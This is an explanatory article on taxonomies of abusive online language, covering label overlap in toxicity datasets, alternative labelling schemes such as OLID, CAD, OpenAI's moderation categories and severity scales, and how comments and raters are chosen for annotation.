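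When abuse is implicit, a message's labels also depend on the reader. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." A rater who sees the slur on the person's background will probably record both an insult and an identity attack, while one who takes the remark for sympathy will record neither. Misreading a veiled message can therefore lead a rater to omit all its labels, whereas a rater who overlooks a mild swear word in an open insult omits only the profanity label.

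Waseem and colleagues argue that these two questions account for the differences between kinds of abuse, but they aren't enough to separate the five categories. "You're a fool" and "I'll slap you" are both directed and explicit, yet one is an insult and the other a threat. The table also has no place for "Where's the d*mn bus?", which is profane but has no target. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, adds undirected profanity and indecent language to abuse of a person, an entity or a group. The typology is useful here mainly for its method, which replaces the single question "What kind of abuse is this?" with several smaller ones whose answers don't exclude each other.

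### Counting the overlap

Some of the Wikipedia comments from the 2018 Kaggle contest belong to more than one category, as the label counts show. Of the 159,571 comments in the training set, Noever (2018), in *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, counted 143,346 without any label, which leaves 16,225 with at least one. Alshamrani and colleagues list 8,449 comments labelled obscene, 7,877 insult, 1,405 identity hate and 478 threat. These labels total 18,209, about 2,000 more than the number of labelled comments, so some comments must have more than one.

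*Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (Larochelle and Khoury, 2020) gives larger totals, 12,140 obscene comments and 689 threats, evidently because it includes the contest's test comments. Combining these totals with the number of comments in the training set would exaggerate the overlap.

The real overlap is far greater than 2,000 labels, because many of the 16,225 comments are labelled only "toxic". Noever's comparison of 62 classifiers, which put every comment into exactly one class, makes it possible to estimate how many. The sizes of his classes are consistent with his keeping only the last label, in the data file's order, when a comment had several (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate).

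| Label | Comments with the label | Comments left in that class | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,294 | about 5,660 | 63% |
| Obscene | 8,449 | about 2,230 | 74% |
| Threat | 478 | 163 | 66% |
| Insult | 7,877 | about 6,720 | 15% |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | about 1,400 | none |

If that was his rule, the 5,660 comments left under "toxic" had no other label. Another 41 were severely toxic but belonged to none of the four categories. The remaining comments, roughly 10,520, would then have 18,209 category labels between them, an average of 1.7 each.

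The same figures can be used to estimate how many comments were both obscene and insulting, the most common pair. The two labels were applied 16,326 times in total, and only about 10,520 comments could have had either one, so at least 5,800 must have had both. The number can't be much above 6,200, because about 2,230 of the 8,449 obscene comments stayed in the obscene class and so were not insults. About seven in ten obscene comments were therefore also insults. The 1,160 or so insults missing from the insult class must all have been placed in the identity-hate class, because identity hate is the only label after insult in the file. So about 83% of identity-hate comments were also insults, but only 15% of insults were also identity hate.

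*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), which uses the Wikipedia comments as a test, reports an average of 0.2 labels per comment, counting all six labels. This average is low because nine comments in ten have no label, and it obscures the overlap among the rest. Comments with at least one label have about two on average.

Pooling the answers of raters who disagree about the category can produce some of the overlap, but not all of it. According to TensorFlow, a Wikipedia comment has a label if the majority of its raters chose it. If the same raters answered both questions, two majorities must share at least one person, who thought that both labels applied. Alshamrani and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because one of them labelled all 5,958 of their YouTube comments alone. That person found 4,126 toxic comments and gave them 5,355 category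 labels, so some comments must have had more than one, even before allowing for the toxic comments that fitted no category.

### Containment, frequent overlap and independence

One label can fall entirely within another, as severe toxicity falls within toxicity. Saeed and colleagues found that every severely toxic Wikipedia comment was also labelled toxic, in both the training and the test data. The toxic label therefore adds no information about a comment already known to be severely toxic, though most toxic comments are not severely toxic.

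Some comments belong to another category without being labelled toxic, even though the categories are supposed to be types of toxic content. This is true of 931 of the 16,225 labelled Wikipedia comments, while the other 15,294 have the toxic label. Friendly swearing may explain some of the 931. A researcher who looks for insults or threats only among the toxic comments will miss a few.

The categories often overlap, but usually one doesn't contain another. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) examines 532 toxic comments from code reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. About 72% fitted more than one of the study's eleven forms of toxicity. In one comment, which the researchers classed as both profanity and insult, a reviewer swore, called a colleague stupid and asked whether he had even looked at the code. The 72% isn't directly comparable with the Wikipedia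 figures, because eleven forms offer more chances for overlap than five categories do.

Overlap seems to be greatest in the most hostile comments. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 89% of the comments that participants rated "extremely toxic" were insults and 85% were identity attacks. Those shares add up to 174%, so at least 74% of the comments must have been both. Severely toxic comments on Wikipedia also usually had several labels. The data science project *toxic comments* tabulated every combination of labels in the training set and found only one severely toxic comment that was labelled a threat and an insult but neither obscene nor identity hate.

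Categories sometimes overlap by definition. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes RabakBench, a multilingual safety benchmark with two levels of hate. The higher level, which covers harm or violence against protected groups, and the physical violence category overlapped more than any other pair. Because the definition of severe hate includes violence, this overlap is weak evidence of how haters behave. The remaining categories were largely separate.

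Two labels are statistically independent if the share of messages with both equals the product of their separate shares. In the Wikipedia training set, 5.3% of comments are obscene and 4.9% are insults. If the labels were independent, 0.26% of comments, or about 417, would have both. At least 5,800 comments have both, about fourteen times as many.

*A feast for trolls* (2021) contains figures much closer to independence. It describes a system that finds toxic messages and shows them to users, who can reply to or report them. About 50% of the reported messages had the label racism, 25% had the label threat, and 10% had both. If the labels were independent, 12.5% would have both. These figures leave out all the harmless messages, which have neither label, so they don't show that racism and threats are unrelated in ordinary conversation.

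Leaving out harmless messages can make a strong link between two categories disappear. Across a whole collection of Wikipedia comments, the obscene and insult labels look strongly linked. Among the roughly 10,520 comments that belong to at least one category, however, about 6,330 would have both labels if the two were independent, and between 5,800 and 6,200 actually do, so the labels look slightly opposed. A claim that two categories are independent therefore means little without a description of the group of messages used to calculate the shares.

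### Why the overlap looks different from each side

The share of insults that are identity attacks can differ greatly from the share of identity attacks that are insults. In *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022) counted 2,244 insults and 4,494 identity attacks among 9,930 Reddit comments. Both labels applied to 2,141 comments, which is 95% of the insults but only 48% of the identity attacks.

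Both percentages describe the same 2,141 comments. They differ because there are twice as many identity attacks as insults, so the same overlap takes up half as large a share of them. In general, if P(A) is the base rate of label A, and P(A given B) is the share of messages with label B that also have label A, then

P(A given B) / P(B given A) = P(A) / P(B).

A sentence such as "insults and identity attacks overlap by 95%" is therefore incomplete. It has to specify which label comes first.

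Identity attacks are common here because of how the comments were chosen. Dacon and colleagues took them from the sexual orientation and gender part of RedditBias, a collection built to study prejudice. Insults in such a collection will usually be about somebody's identity. The pattern was reversed on Wikipedia, where people mostly argue about articles. Most identity-hate comments there were insults, but few insults were identity hate.

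The labels behind the 95% and 48% came from the classifier Detoxify, not from human raters. Dacon and colleagues counted a label as present if its score was at least 0.5. One comment, which called trans lesbians mentally ill, scored 0.71 for identity attack and 0.45 for insult, so it counted only as an identity attack, though most people would surely find it insulting. With a threshold of 0.4, it would have had both labels. The 48% may reflect Detoxify's tendency to give insults low scores as much as the content of the comments.

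To check Detoxify's labels, Dacon and colleagues had fifteen raters, all LGBTQIA+ people, activists or allies, judge 1,000 of the comments, first as toxic or not and then, if toxic, for the other labels. The raters agreed well with one another, and the researchers saw no significant differences between the raters' labels and Detoxify's. But the paper does not report how often the human labels overlapped, so the check supports the classifier in general without confirming the 95% or the 48%.

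Percentages for very small categories need additional care because a few different decisions by the classifier can change them noticeably. Only 28 of the 9,930 comments counted as threats, and 27 of those (96%) were also identity attacks. Those 27 comments made up 0.6% of all identity attacks.

### Would one label per message be enough?

Giving each message only one label has practical advantages. A moderator makes one decision per message, and a website's rules are easier to understand if each offence has one name and one penalty. Reports are easy to read because the shares of the categories add up to 100%. Raters also have less to do. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 15 categories of harmful content, so full labelling requires 15 decisions per item. Its dataset has full labels for 10,000 validation and test items and a single label for each of 88,762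 training items.

Raters can agree on one category for a message even when it also fits another. For *STEMTOX* (2025), three raters sorted each of 4,854 toxic memes into one of three classes: hateful, dangerous or offensive. Majority voting failed for only 26 memes, some of which seemed to belong in more than one class. The vote may have hidden similar overlap in other memes, because it recorded only one class for each. If two raters chose "hateful" for a meme that was also dangerous, the final label omitted the danger.

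*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) compared two ways of labelling the same 3,000 posts as benign, negative, toxic or spam. With one label per post, 259 were toxic. When posts could have several labels, 472 were toxic, so using single labels would have underestimated the number of toxic posts by 45%. Only six of the 472 were labelled toxic alone. Most of the others were also negative, and 106 were also spam. Twenty-six were both toxic and benign, including an enthusiastic comment about a television show in which the writer used a strong swear word.

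When each message can have only one label, a rule has to decide which label to keep, and some categories lose more messages than others. Noever's version of the Wikipedia data put two thirds of the threats in the insult and identity-hate classes, while identity hate lost no messages. The order of the labels didn't matter much for his purpose, which was to compare classifiers, but it would matter to a moderator who relied on the threat class to find people in danger. Putting threats first would solve that problem, but some insults and identity attacks would then be counted only as threats.

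To keep penalties simple, a website can apply only the penalty for a threat when a message is both a threat and an insult, and still record both labels. If it recorded only "threat", nobody could tell from the label whether the message was also an insult. The remaining argument for single labels is that they require asking raters fewer questions. This is a fair argument for a small website that only needs to decide what to hide, but a weak one for a dataset that other people will use to count insults or threats.

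Another objection is that closely related labels aren't worth collecting separately, even if several can apply to one message. According to *toxic comments*, the toxic, obscene and insult labels were the most strongly correlated in the Wikipedia data. If most obscene comments are insults and vice versa, a classifier that predicts one label can also predict the other fairly well. Separate labels add little to a filter that hides anything toxic.

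An overlap of 5,800 to 6,200 leaves at least 2,200 obscene Wikipedia comments that aren't insults and at least 1,600 insults that aren't obscene. "Where's the d*mn bus?" belongs in the first group, and "Did you work that out all by yourself, Peter?" in the second. Many moderators would want to treat the two groups differently, which they can't do if one label covers both.

Correlation is also a poor guide to whether a rare label is worth having. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for labels that are unrelated, but two labels with very different base rates can't reach 1. If a rare label with base rate p lies entirely inside a common one with base rate q, the coefficient is

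√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

Threats make up 0.3% of the Wikipedia comments and toxic comments 9.6%. Even if every threat were toxic, the correlation between the two labels would be only about 0.17, so a low correlation doesn't mean that the labels are unrelated. The threat label would still be useful in that case, because it would pick out, from more than 15,000 toxic comments, the 478 that a moderator most needs to read quickly.

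## How else can abusive content be divided?

The five categories are separate yes-or-no questions. Other schemes allow only one label per comment, arrange the questions in a tree, give some combinations their own category, or measure how severe the abuse is. Suppose someone writes, "We'll break the legs of every d*mn Methodist in this town." Under the five categories, this is profanity, a threat and an identity attack, and under Perspective's broad definition it is also an insult. Every alternative loses some of this information, but several add other details, such as which group the writer meant.

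### One class for each message

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) wanted to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive, because earlier classifiers had often confused the two. They searched Twitter for words that internet users had reported to Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Paid raters then sorted the tweets into three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. Of the 24,802 tweets in the final collection, 76% were offensive, about 17% were neither and 5% were hate speech.

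The Methodist message is hate speech, which Davidson and colleagues define as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean or insult its members. They add that hate speech may threaten or incite violence in extreme cases, but they don't give those cases a separate class, so the message gets the same label as "Methodists are fools". "I'll break your d*mn legs, Peter" doesn't target a group, so it goes into the offensive class with friendly swearing. Because both classes mix threats with other messages, the labels can't be used to count threats.

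The raters usually treated racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as only offensive, although the definition doesn't contain this distinction. A low count of hateful tweets about women in this collection may therefore reflect the raters' view of sexism more than what people wrote.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, chose which classes to keep based on how raters used them. They started with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Five raters judged each of 300 tweets and could choose several kinds of abuse. Founta and colleagues then collected at least ten new judgements, and usually about twenty, for each of 88 tweets that the raters had found inappropriate. Raters rarely agreed on the kind of abuse.

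After these trials, Founta and colleagues dropped the "cyberbullying" label. Raters hardly ever chose it, and cyberbullying typically involves repeated acts that a single tweet can't show. They merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one class called "abusive" and kept "hateful" separate. With the shorter list, at least four of five raters agreed on almost 70% of the 300 tweets, although Founta and colleagues acknowledge this was partly because the task was simpler. They then collected labels for 80,000 tweets.

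There is a good case for merging "offensive" and "abusive", because their definitions were nearly identical and the votes for them in the second trial were more alike than those for any other pair. The case for adding "aggressive" is weaker. The correlation between votes for "abusive" and "aggressive" fell from 0.20 in the first trial to 0.01 in the second, although the rank correlation was still a modest 0.27.

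The merger also removed the labels closest to a threat. Founta and colleagues had defined aggressive behaviour as angry, often violent and intended to do damage, and their definition of cyberbullying mentioned force and threats. In the final scheme, the Methodist message is "hateful", but a threat against Peter gets the same label as a rude remark, "abusive". Confusion among raters shows that the definitions didn't separate two labels, but a moderator may still need to distinguish them.

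### A tree of questions

A decision tree replaces one choice among many with a series of simpler ones. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) used a three-level tree to label the 14,100 tweets in the OLID dataset. Raters first decided whether a tweet was offensive, a category that covers insults, threats and any swearing. If it was, they decided whether it had a target, and if so, whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event.

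| Result | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Not offensive | 9,460 |
| Offensive, no target | 551 |
| Offensive, aimed at an individual | 2,507 |
| Offensive, aimed at a group | 1,152 |
| Offensive, aimed at something else | 430 |

Under this scheme, the Methodist message is offensive, targeted and aimed at a group. Those labels don't show that it contains a threat of violence, because insults and threats share one label at the second level. They don't show the swear word either, because profanity has a label only when it is untargeted. A researcher who took 551 as the number of profane tweets would miss every tweet whose writer swore at somebody.

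In OLID, an attack on a group is not necessarily an identity attack. Zampieri and colleagues counted people with a shared political affiliation as a group, and they found half of their tweets by searching for political terms such as "liberals", "MAGA" and "gun control". An insult to liberals therefore has the same three labels as the threat to Methodists. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), which describes a later contest, keeps the label's name but omits political affiliation from its definition. The definition still includes the words "other common characteristic", which could cover political affiliation.

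Each level of a tree also leaves less data for the next. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026), which still uses OLID, has 860 test tweets for the first question, 240 for the second and 213 for the third. A mistake at the top removes the labels below it. "Did you work that out all by yourself, Peter?" plainly has a target, but if raters find it inoffensive, they don't record the target.

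In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built a hierarchy with more categories for their Contextual Abuse Dataset, which contains about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments. They divided abuse by whether it targets an identity (such as a religion or nationality), an affiliation (such as a party, trade union or occupation) or a particular person. Abuse of an identity or an affiliation has five subtypes: open insults, veiled hostility, threats, dehumanisation and praise for hateful acts or people. Raters could apply several labels, and about a tenth of the entries that weren't neutral had more than one main category.

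Here the Methodist message is a threat directed at an identity. The raters also recorded the target, so the labels would show that the group was Methodists and would leave out only the swear word. The tree has no label for a threat against an individual, because Vidgen and colleagues divided abuse of a person only by whether that person was taking part in the conversation. Their definition of a threat is unusually wide. It includes social exclusion and emotional abuse, and their example is a demand that immigrants be thrown out of the country. Even so, only 31 of 2,712 labels for identity-directed abuse were threats.

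Two further categories cover messages that software often mistakes for abuse. The first is slurs used without hate, such as a reclaimed slur in a birthday greeting between gay friends. The second is counter speech, in which someone challenges another person's abuse. Raters can recognise counter speech only if they have read the earlier posts, so Vidgen and colleagues showed them whole conversations. Between a quarter and a third of the labels for abuse also depended on earlier posts.

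### Categories that name a combination

Separate labels for threats and identity attacks don't show whether a threat is aimed at the identity group. "Methodists are fools, and I'll slap you, Peter" gets both labels, as does the message about broken legs, but only the second threatens Methodists. A combined category for threats against identity groups distinguishes the two.

OpenAI's moderation service has a category called "hate/threatening" for hateful content that threatens or calls for violence. The category goes back to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which argued that a call to kill all members of a group can have different consequences from a claim that they are dishonest. Such content made up 0.017% of a sample of requests that people sent to OpenAI's models, or about one in 6,000.

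The service now has thirteen categories, according to both OpenAI's *Moderation* guide and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026):

| Main category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Threatening |
| Hate | Threatening |
| Illicit (advice on breaking the law) | Violent |
| Self-harm | Intent; instructions |
| Sexual | Minors |
| Violence | Graphic |

The Methodist message fits both hate categories, and arguably harassment and violence. OpenAI limits hate to eight grounds, including religion, race and caste, and treats hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. A threat to break the legs of every chess player would therefore be threatening harassment. Perspective's definition of an identity attack doesn't specify whether such groups count.

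Everything under "hate/threatening" is by definition also hate, but the service scores each category separately, and a narrower category can score higher than the broader one that contains it. In the guide's sample output for a frame from a war film, the score for threatening harassment is about twice the score for harassment. Both scores are close to zero, so the difference doesn't matter in that case, but a developer who checks only the main category could miss a message that the narrower one would catch.

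Five categories can form ten pairs, so a designer who combines categories has to choose which pairs to name. OpenAI named threatening hate and threatening harassment, but has no category for sexual harassment. A demand for nude pictures may score under both "sexual" and "harassment", so it is again unclear whether the two labels describe the same part of the message.

### Adding severity

Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2020), in *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection*, proposed no longer separating insults, threats and hate speech, because raters find them so hard to tell apart. Raters would instead record only what a message is about and how severe it is. They would first note whether the message concerns people or something connected with an identity group, such as a religion, and whether it refers to people by their identity or only personally. They would then compare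 the severity of messages about the same subject.

For the comparison, a rater sees four or five messages and picks the most and the least abusive. If there are N messages in total, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi recommend between 1.5N and 2N such sets. With four messages in a set, each message therefore appears six to eight times. The usual score is

(times picked as most abusive − times picked as least abusive) / times shown.

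If raters see a message eight times, and pick it as the most abusive six times and never as the least abusive, it scores 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing messages avoids a common problem with ordinary rating scales, where one person gives a 3 out of 5 to a message that another would give a 4.

The Methodist message would have the subject "people, Methodists" and presumably a high score. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi suggest that physical threats can be found among the most severe messages about people. But one of their invented examples, a crude message telling somebody to burn in hell, scores 0.9 out of 1 even though its writer doesn't threaten to do anything, so you can't tell from a high score whether a message is a threat or a very nasty insult.

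Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi also recommend rating severity separately for each identity group, with raters who know that group. This should make the judgements better informed, but it makes scores harder to compare across groups. The method ranks a message only against those shown with it, so a message that scores 0.8 among messages about Methodists may be less severe than one that scores 0.8 among messages about Muslims. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi proposed the framework but had not yet tested it.

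*AbuseAnalyzer* (Chandra, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) sorts 4,120 abusive posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, into three fixed levels of severity. "Biased attitude" covers trolling, sarcasm and accusations. "Act of bias and discrimination" covers racism and sexism, but also calling someone stupid or ugly. "Violence and genocide" covers threats and extremism. If a post fitted two levels, raters chose the more severe. The Methodist message therefore belongs in the third level, with "group" recorded as its target.

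These levels are categories in a fixed order, so a vague threat always ranks above the cruellest racist remark, regardless of how the people who receive them would rank them. The rule for posts that fit two levels does have a practical advantage, because it keeps every threat that raters recognise in the top class.

Kennedy and colleagues use a continuous scale of hate speech in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). A Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, combines answers to several questions into one measurement. A faceted version also allows for some raters being stricter than others. In its simplest form, with yes-or-no questions, the model is

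ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − δ − ρ,

where P is the probability that a rater answers "yes", θ is the message's position on the scale, δ is how extreme a message must be to earn a "yes" to that question, and ρ is the rater's strictness. If θ is 2 and δ is 1, an average rater with ρ = 0 has a 73% chance of answering "yes", while a stricter one with ρ = 1 has a 50% chance. Two raters can therefore disagree without either being wrong about the message. The final number still shows only how hateful a message is, so a user who wants to know why the Methodist message scores highly needs the separate answers as well.

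Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, kept categories and gave each one its own levels. Their scheme is for the answers of AI chatbots and has eleven topics, including hate and discrimination, violent crime, sexual content and profanity. Each has four levels of severity above "safe". They based the levels on seven considerations, such as whether a text discusses harmful behaviour or encourages it, and whether it targets an individual or a group. The levels for profanity are:

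| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion of bad language for educational purposes |
| 2 | Swear words, slang and other inappropriate language |
| 3 | Curses and insults that demean an individual; crude sexual terms |
| 4 | Curses and insults aimed at an identity group |

In the terms of the five-category scheme, moving from level 2 to level 3 largely means moving from profanity to insult, and level 4 adds an identity attack. The five-category scheme treats these as different kinds of content, while the level-based scheme treats them as higher degrees of the same kind. The Methodist message could be level 4 profanity, but it also fits the top level of hate and discrimination, which includes intent to commit a hate crime.

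The levels can't be compared across topics. Level 4 means "extreme risk" everywhere, but for violent crime it includes promoting mass killings, and for intellectual property it includes reproducing paragraphs of a book without citing them. Within a topic, however, the levels show how severe the harm is. A classifier's ordinary score doesn't, because it measures confidence, and a classifier can be very sure that a message is mildly harmful. Yin and colleagues examined 279 requests for which they had several harmful answers of different severity. When they ranked the answers by the confidence of the safety classifier LlamaGuard3, the order was wrong for 56 requests. When they used their own classifier's confidence, it was wrong for 80.

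### Rudeness and intolerance

Scholars of political communication divide abuse by its effect on democratic debate. *Beyond Hate* (2026) draws on Rossini's distinction between incivility, which is mainly rudeness, and intolerance, which attacks people's rights or identities or the idea of a plural society. A comment can be uncivil but tolerant, such as "That's a d*mn stupid tax", or polite but intolerant, such as "With respect, Methodists should not be allowed to vote". Rossini found that incivility can occur in productive political discussion, while intolerance appears in settings where it does more harm.

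In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) turned this distinction into a multi-label scheme and applied it to just over 40,000 tweets about immigration. Incivility covers profanities, insults, outrage and character assassination; intolerance covers discrimination and hostility. Of the five categories, profanity and insults keep their own labels, while identity attacks fall mostly under intolerance. The Methodist message would be labelled for profanity and probably for hostility. The scheme has no separate label for threats, which is a serious gap for moderators but less so for researchers studying whether rude debates are also intolerant.

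*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* suggests that readers make a similar distinction. Condescension was the most common of its six attributes, at 5.5% of about 44,000 news-site comments. But raters accepted most comments that were only condescending, dismissive or sarcastic, and their judgement that a comment was unhealthy was closely linked only to hostility and antagonism.

### What remains of the five categories in lists for AI systems?

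Companies that check chatbots need longer lists, because a polite answer can explain how to build a bomb. The five categories make up a small part of these lists, and none of them keeps quite its old meaning:

| Category | OpenAI, thirteen categories | Yin and colleagues, eleven topics |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Disappears | Survives, but includes insults and threatening words |
| Insult | Merges into harassment | Split between profanity and hate |
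| Threat | Split between harassment and hate | Spread over profanity, violent crime, hate and non-violent crime |
| Identity attack | Survives as hate, with a fixed list of grounds | Survives as hate, but with a much wider meaning |
| Sexually explicit | Survives, but only for content meant to arouse or to promote sexual services | Survives, with a separate topic for sex-related crime |

OpenAI's omission of profanity makes sense for its purpose, because a chatbot that swears is seldom dangerous and a developer who objects to swearing can search for the words. OpenAI also improves on Goyal and colleagues, who counted encouraging self-harm as a threat, by giving it a separate category.

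The treatment of sexual content is also more precise. OpenAI excludes sex education, which Perspective's definition includes if taken literally. Yin and colleagues put sexual harassment under sex-related crime, separate from explicit descriptions. Their categories are less helpful for threats, which are spread over several topics. "Threatening words" is a subtopic of profanity, and "intimidation" is a subtopic of non-violent illegal activity.

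### Why matching names isn't enough

Abusive messages are rare, so researchers often want to combine several datasets to get enough examples. The obvious method, matching categories that have the same name, goes wrong even with the most common names.

The label "offensive" includes hate speech in OLID but excludes it in the collection by Davidson and colleagues. If a programmer merged the two collections, matched their "offensive" labels and treated everything else as harmless, more than a thousand hateful tweets would become examples of harmless speech. A classifier trained on the result would learn to treat the threat to Methodists as acceptable.

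The meaning of "abusive" also varies between datasets. It includes identity-based hate in the Contextual Abuse Dataset but not in the final labels of Founta and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether "abusive" or "offensive" is broader. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), "offensive" covers more because abuse implies intention. Founta and colleagues told their raters nearly the opposite, that offensive language aims to insult a target while abusive language may only express strong emotion.

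"Hate" has similar problems. OpenAI's category covers only hate based on one of eight grounds, whereas Yin and colleagues include hostility towards a city, a government or a company. According to Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, Fortuna and colleagues concluded that such differences in definition make most public datasets incompatible.

A missing label causes a less obvious error. The table shows how each scheme would probably record the Methodist message, and which of three original labels a user could recover from that record alone.

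| Scheme | Record of the message | Profanity | Threat | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Zampieri and colleagues | Offensive, targeted, group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Identity-directed, threatening | Unknown | Yes, in a wide sense | Yes |
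| OpenAI | Hate, hate/threatening | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi | People, Methodists, high severity | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Chandra and colleagues | Group, violence and genocide | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Yin and colleagues | Hate and discrimination, level 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Profanities, hostility | Yes | Unknown | Probably |

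If a programmer fills these gaps with zeros, which mean "no" rather than "unknown", the merged data will mark many profane messages as free of profanity, and a classifier trained on the data will learn these errors. The gaps also usually limit conversion to one direction. A "hate/threatening" label can be converted to a threat and an identity attack, but somebody would have to reread a message labeled "hate speech" to decide whether it is "hate/threatening".

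Developers have run into these problems in practice. Markov and colleagues found public datasets useful for building a first, rough classifier, but once they had enough examples labelled under their own scheme, adding academic data could make the classifier worse. They blame the mismatched categories and the difference between short social media posts and the longer texts their system receives. Yin and colleagues used other teams' benchmarks only to test whether their classifier could tell safe from unsafe content, because the topics didn't match.

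When Yin and colleagues trained their classifier to treat level 1 content as unsafe, it did better on their own test but worse on other benchmarks, probably because other teams regard such content as safe. They left level 1 examples out of the final training data for classifying content as safe or unsafe.

Matching definitions instead of names would prevent the worst errors, but it can't correct for how researchers found the messages. Every tweet in Davidson and colleagues' dataset contains a word from Hatebase, including those labelled "neither", some of which contain innocent words such as "bird". Half of OLID comes from searches for political terms. A classifier trained on both may learn to recognise which dataset a tweet came from instead of the abuse in it. A sounder method is to have one group of raters relabel a sample from each dataset under the same instructions. The results would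 show how often "offensive" in one dataset corresponds to "offensive" in the other, and whether merging them is worthwhile.

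## How are comments given their labels?

To build a public dataset of comments with labels such as "threat" or "insult", researchers select comments from a larger collection, show each one to several raters and combine the raters' answers. Each step affects how many threats and insults the dataset contains. Civil Comments, a collection of about two million news-site comments, is the main example here because so much later research relies on it.

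### Choosing the comments

A random sample shows how common each category is, but it contains few examples of the rare ones. About one Civil Comments comment in 434 has the threat label, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 23 threats. Finding 1,000 threats would require about 434,000 comments and, with ten raters for each, about 4.3 million ratings.

Jigsaw avoided this problem by paying for ratings of the whole archive. Few research teams can afford that, so most look for abuse where they expect to find it. Davidson and colleagues searched for words from a hate-speech dictionary, and Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks.

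Kumar and colleagues chose comments by their Perspective scores because they judged purely random sampling "prohibitively expensive". They first had people rate 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of the scale. The raters disagreed most about comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.7 and 0.8, so the researchers took extra comments from the middle and upper-middle of the scale. In the final collection, 65% of comments scored above 0.5.

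A sample like this exaggerates how common abuse is. Suppose 95% of a forum's comments score below 0.5, and insults make up 1% of those and 60% of the rest. Insults are then about 4% of the forum's comments (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%), but 39% of a sample in which 65% of comments have high scores. A researcher who knows how the whole forum's scores are distributed can correct for this by giving low-scoring comments more weight. But each low-scoring comment would then count about 35 times as much as a high-scoring one, so a few wrong labels among them could badly distort the estimate.

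Choosing comments by score also builds the classifier's mistakes into the dataset. Perspective tends to score friendly swearing too high and veiled identity attacks too low, so a collection of high-scoring comments will have too much friendly swearing and too few veiled attacks. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective's scores for 448,000 Civil Comments messages with the raters' labels. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it was more likely to misclassify a harmless comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was weak (0.12), but the error is systematic, so collecting more comments in the same way won't remove it.

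Goyal and colleagues used Perspective's scores to protect their raters from reading too much abuse. They took only 30% of their comments from those scoring above 0.6, so the share of toxic comments in their data partly reflects this precaution.

Civil Comments largely avoids these problems for toxicity, but not for its identity labels, which record the groups that a comment mentions. Only about 450,000 comments have these labels, and Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of them so that raters would often see mentions of identity. Comments that mention a group are toxic more often than average. For example, 28% of comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. The full collection therefore gives a better estimate of how common identity attacks were on these sites than the part with identity labels.

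### Choosing the raters

Most datasets rely on crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. An outside company recruited workers for Goyal and colleagues, all English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35, and tested them with 50 questions about toxicity and its categories. Candidates saw an explanation after each wrong answer and had to get at least 75% right. The company then chose the highest scorers.

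Other teams check raters while they work. In a blog post about the Wikipedia data, Rob (2017) explains that hidden test questions with known answers made up 10% of the task, and that raters could continue only while they answered these accurately. Kumar and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. At the end of the survey, they also asked participants which word had been used to describe the comments (the correct answer was "toxic").

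These checks remove people who click at random, but a test on the meaning of "insult" can also remove people who disagree with the researchers. If the test counts "The minister handled the flood badly" as an insult, careful raters with a narrower idea of insults will lose points. The remaining raters will agree with one another more, partly because the test removed some of those who disagreed. To avoid this, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about Black and LGBTQ people out of their test, because they wanted to see how raters from those groups would judge such comments.

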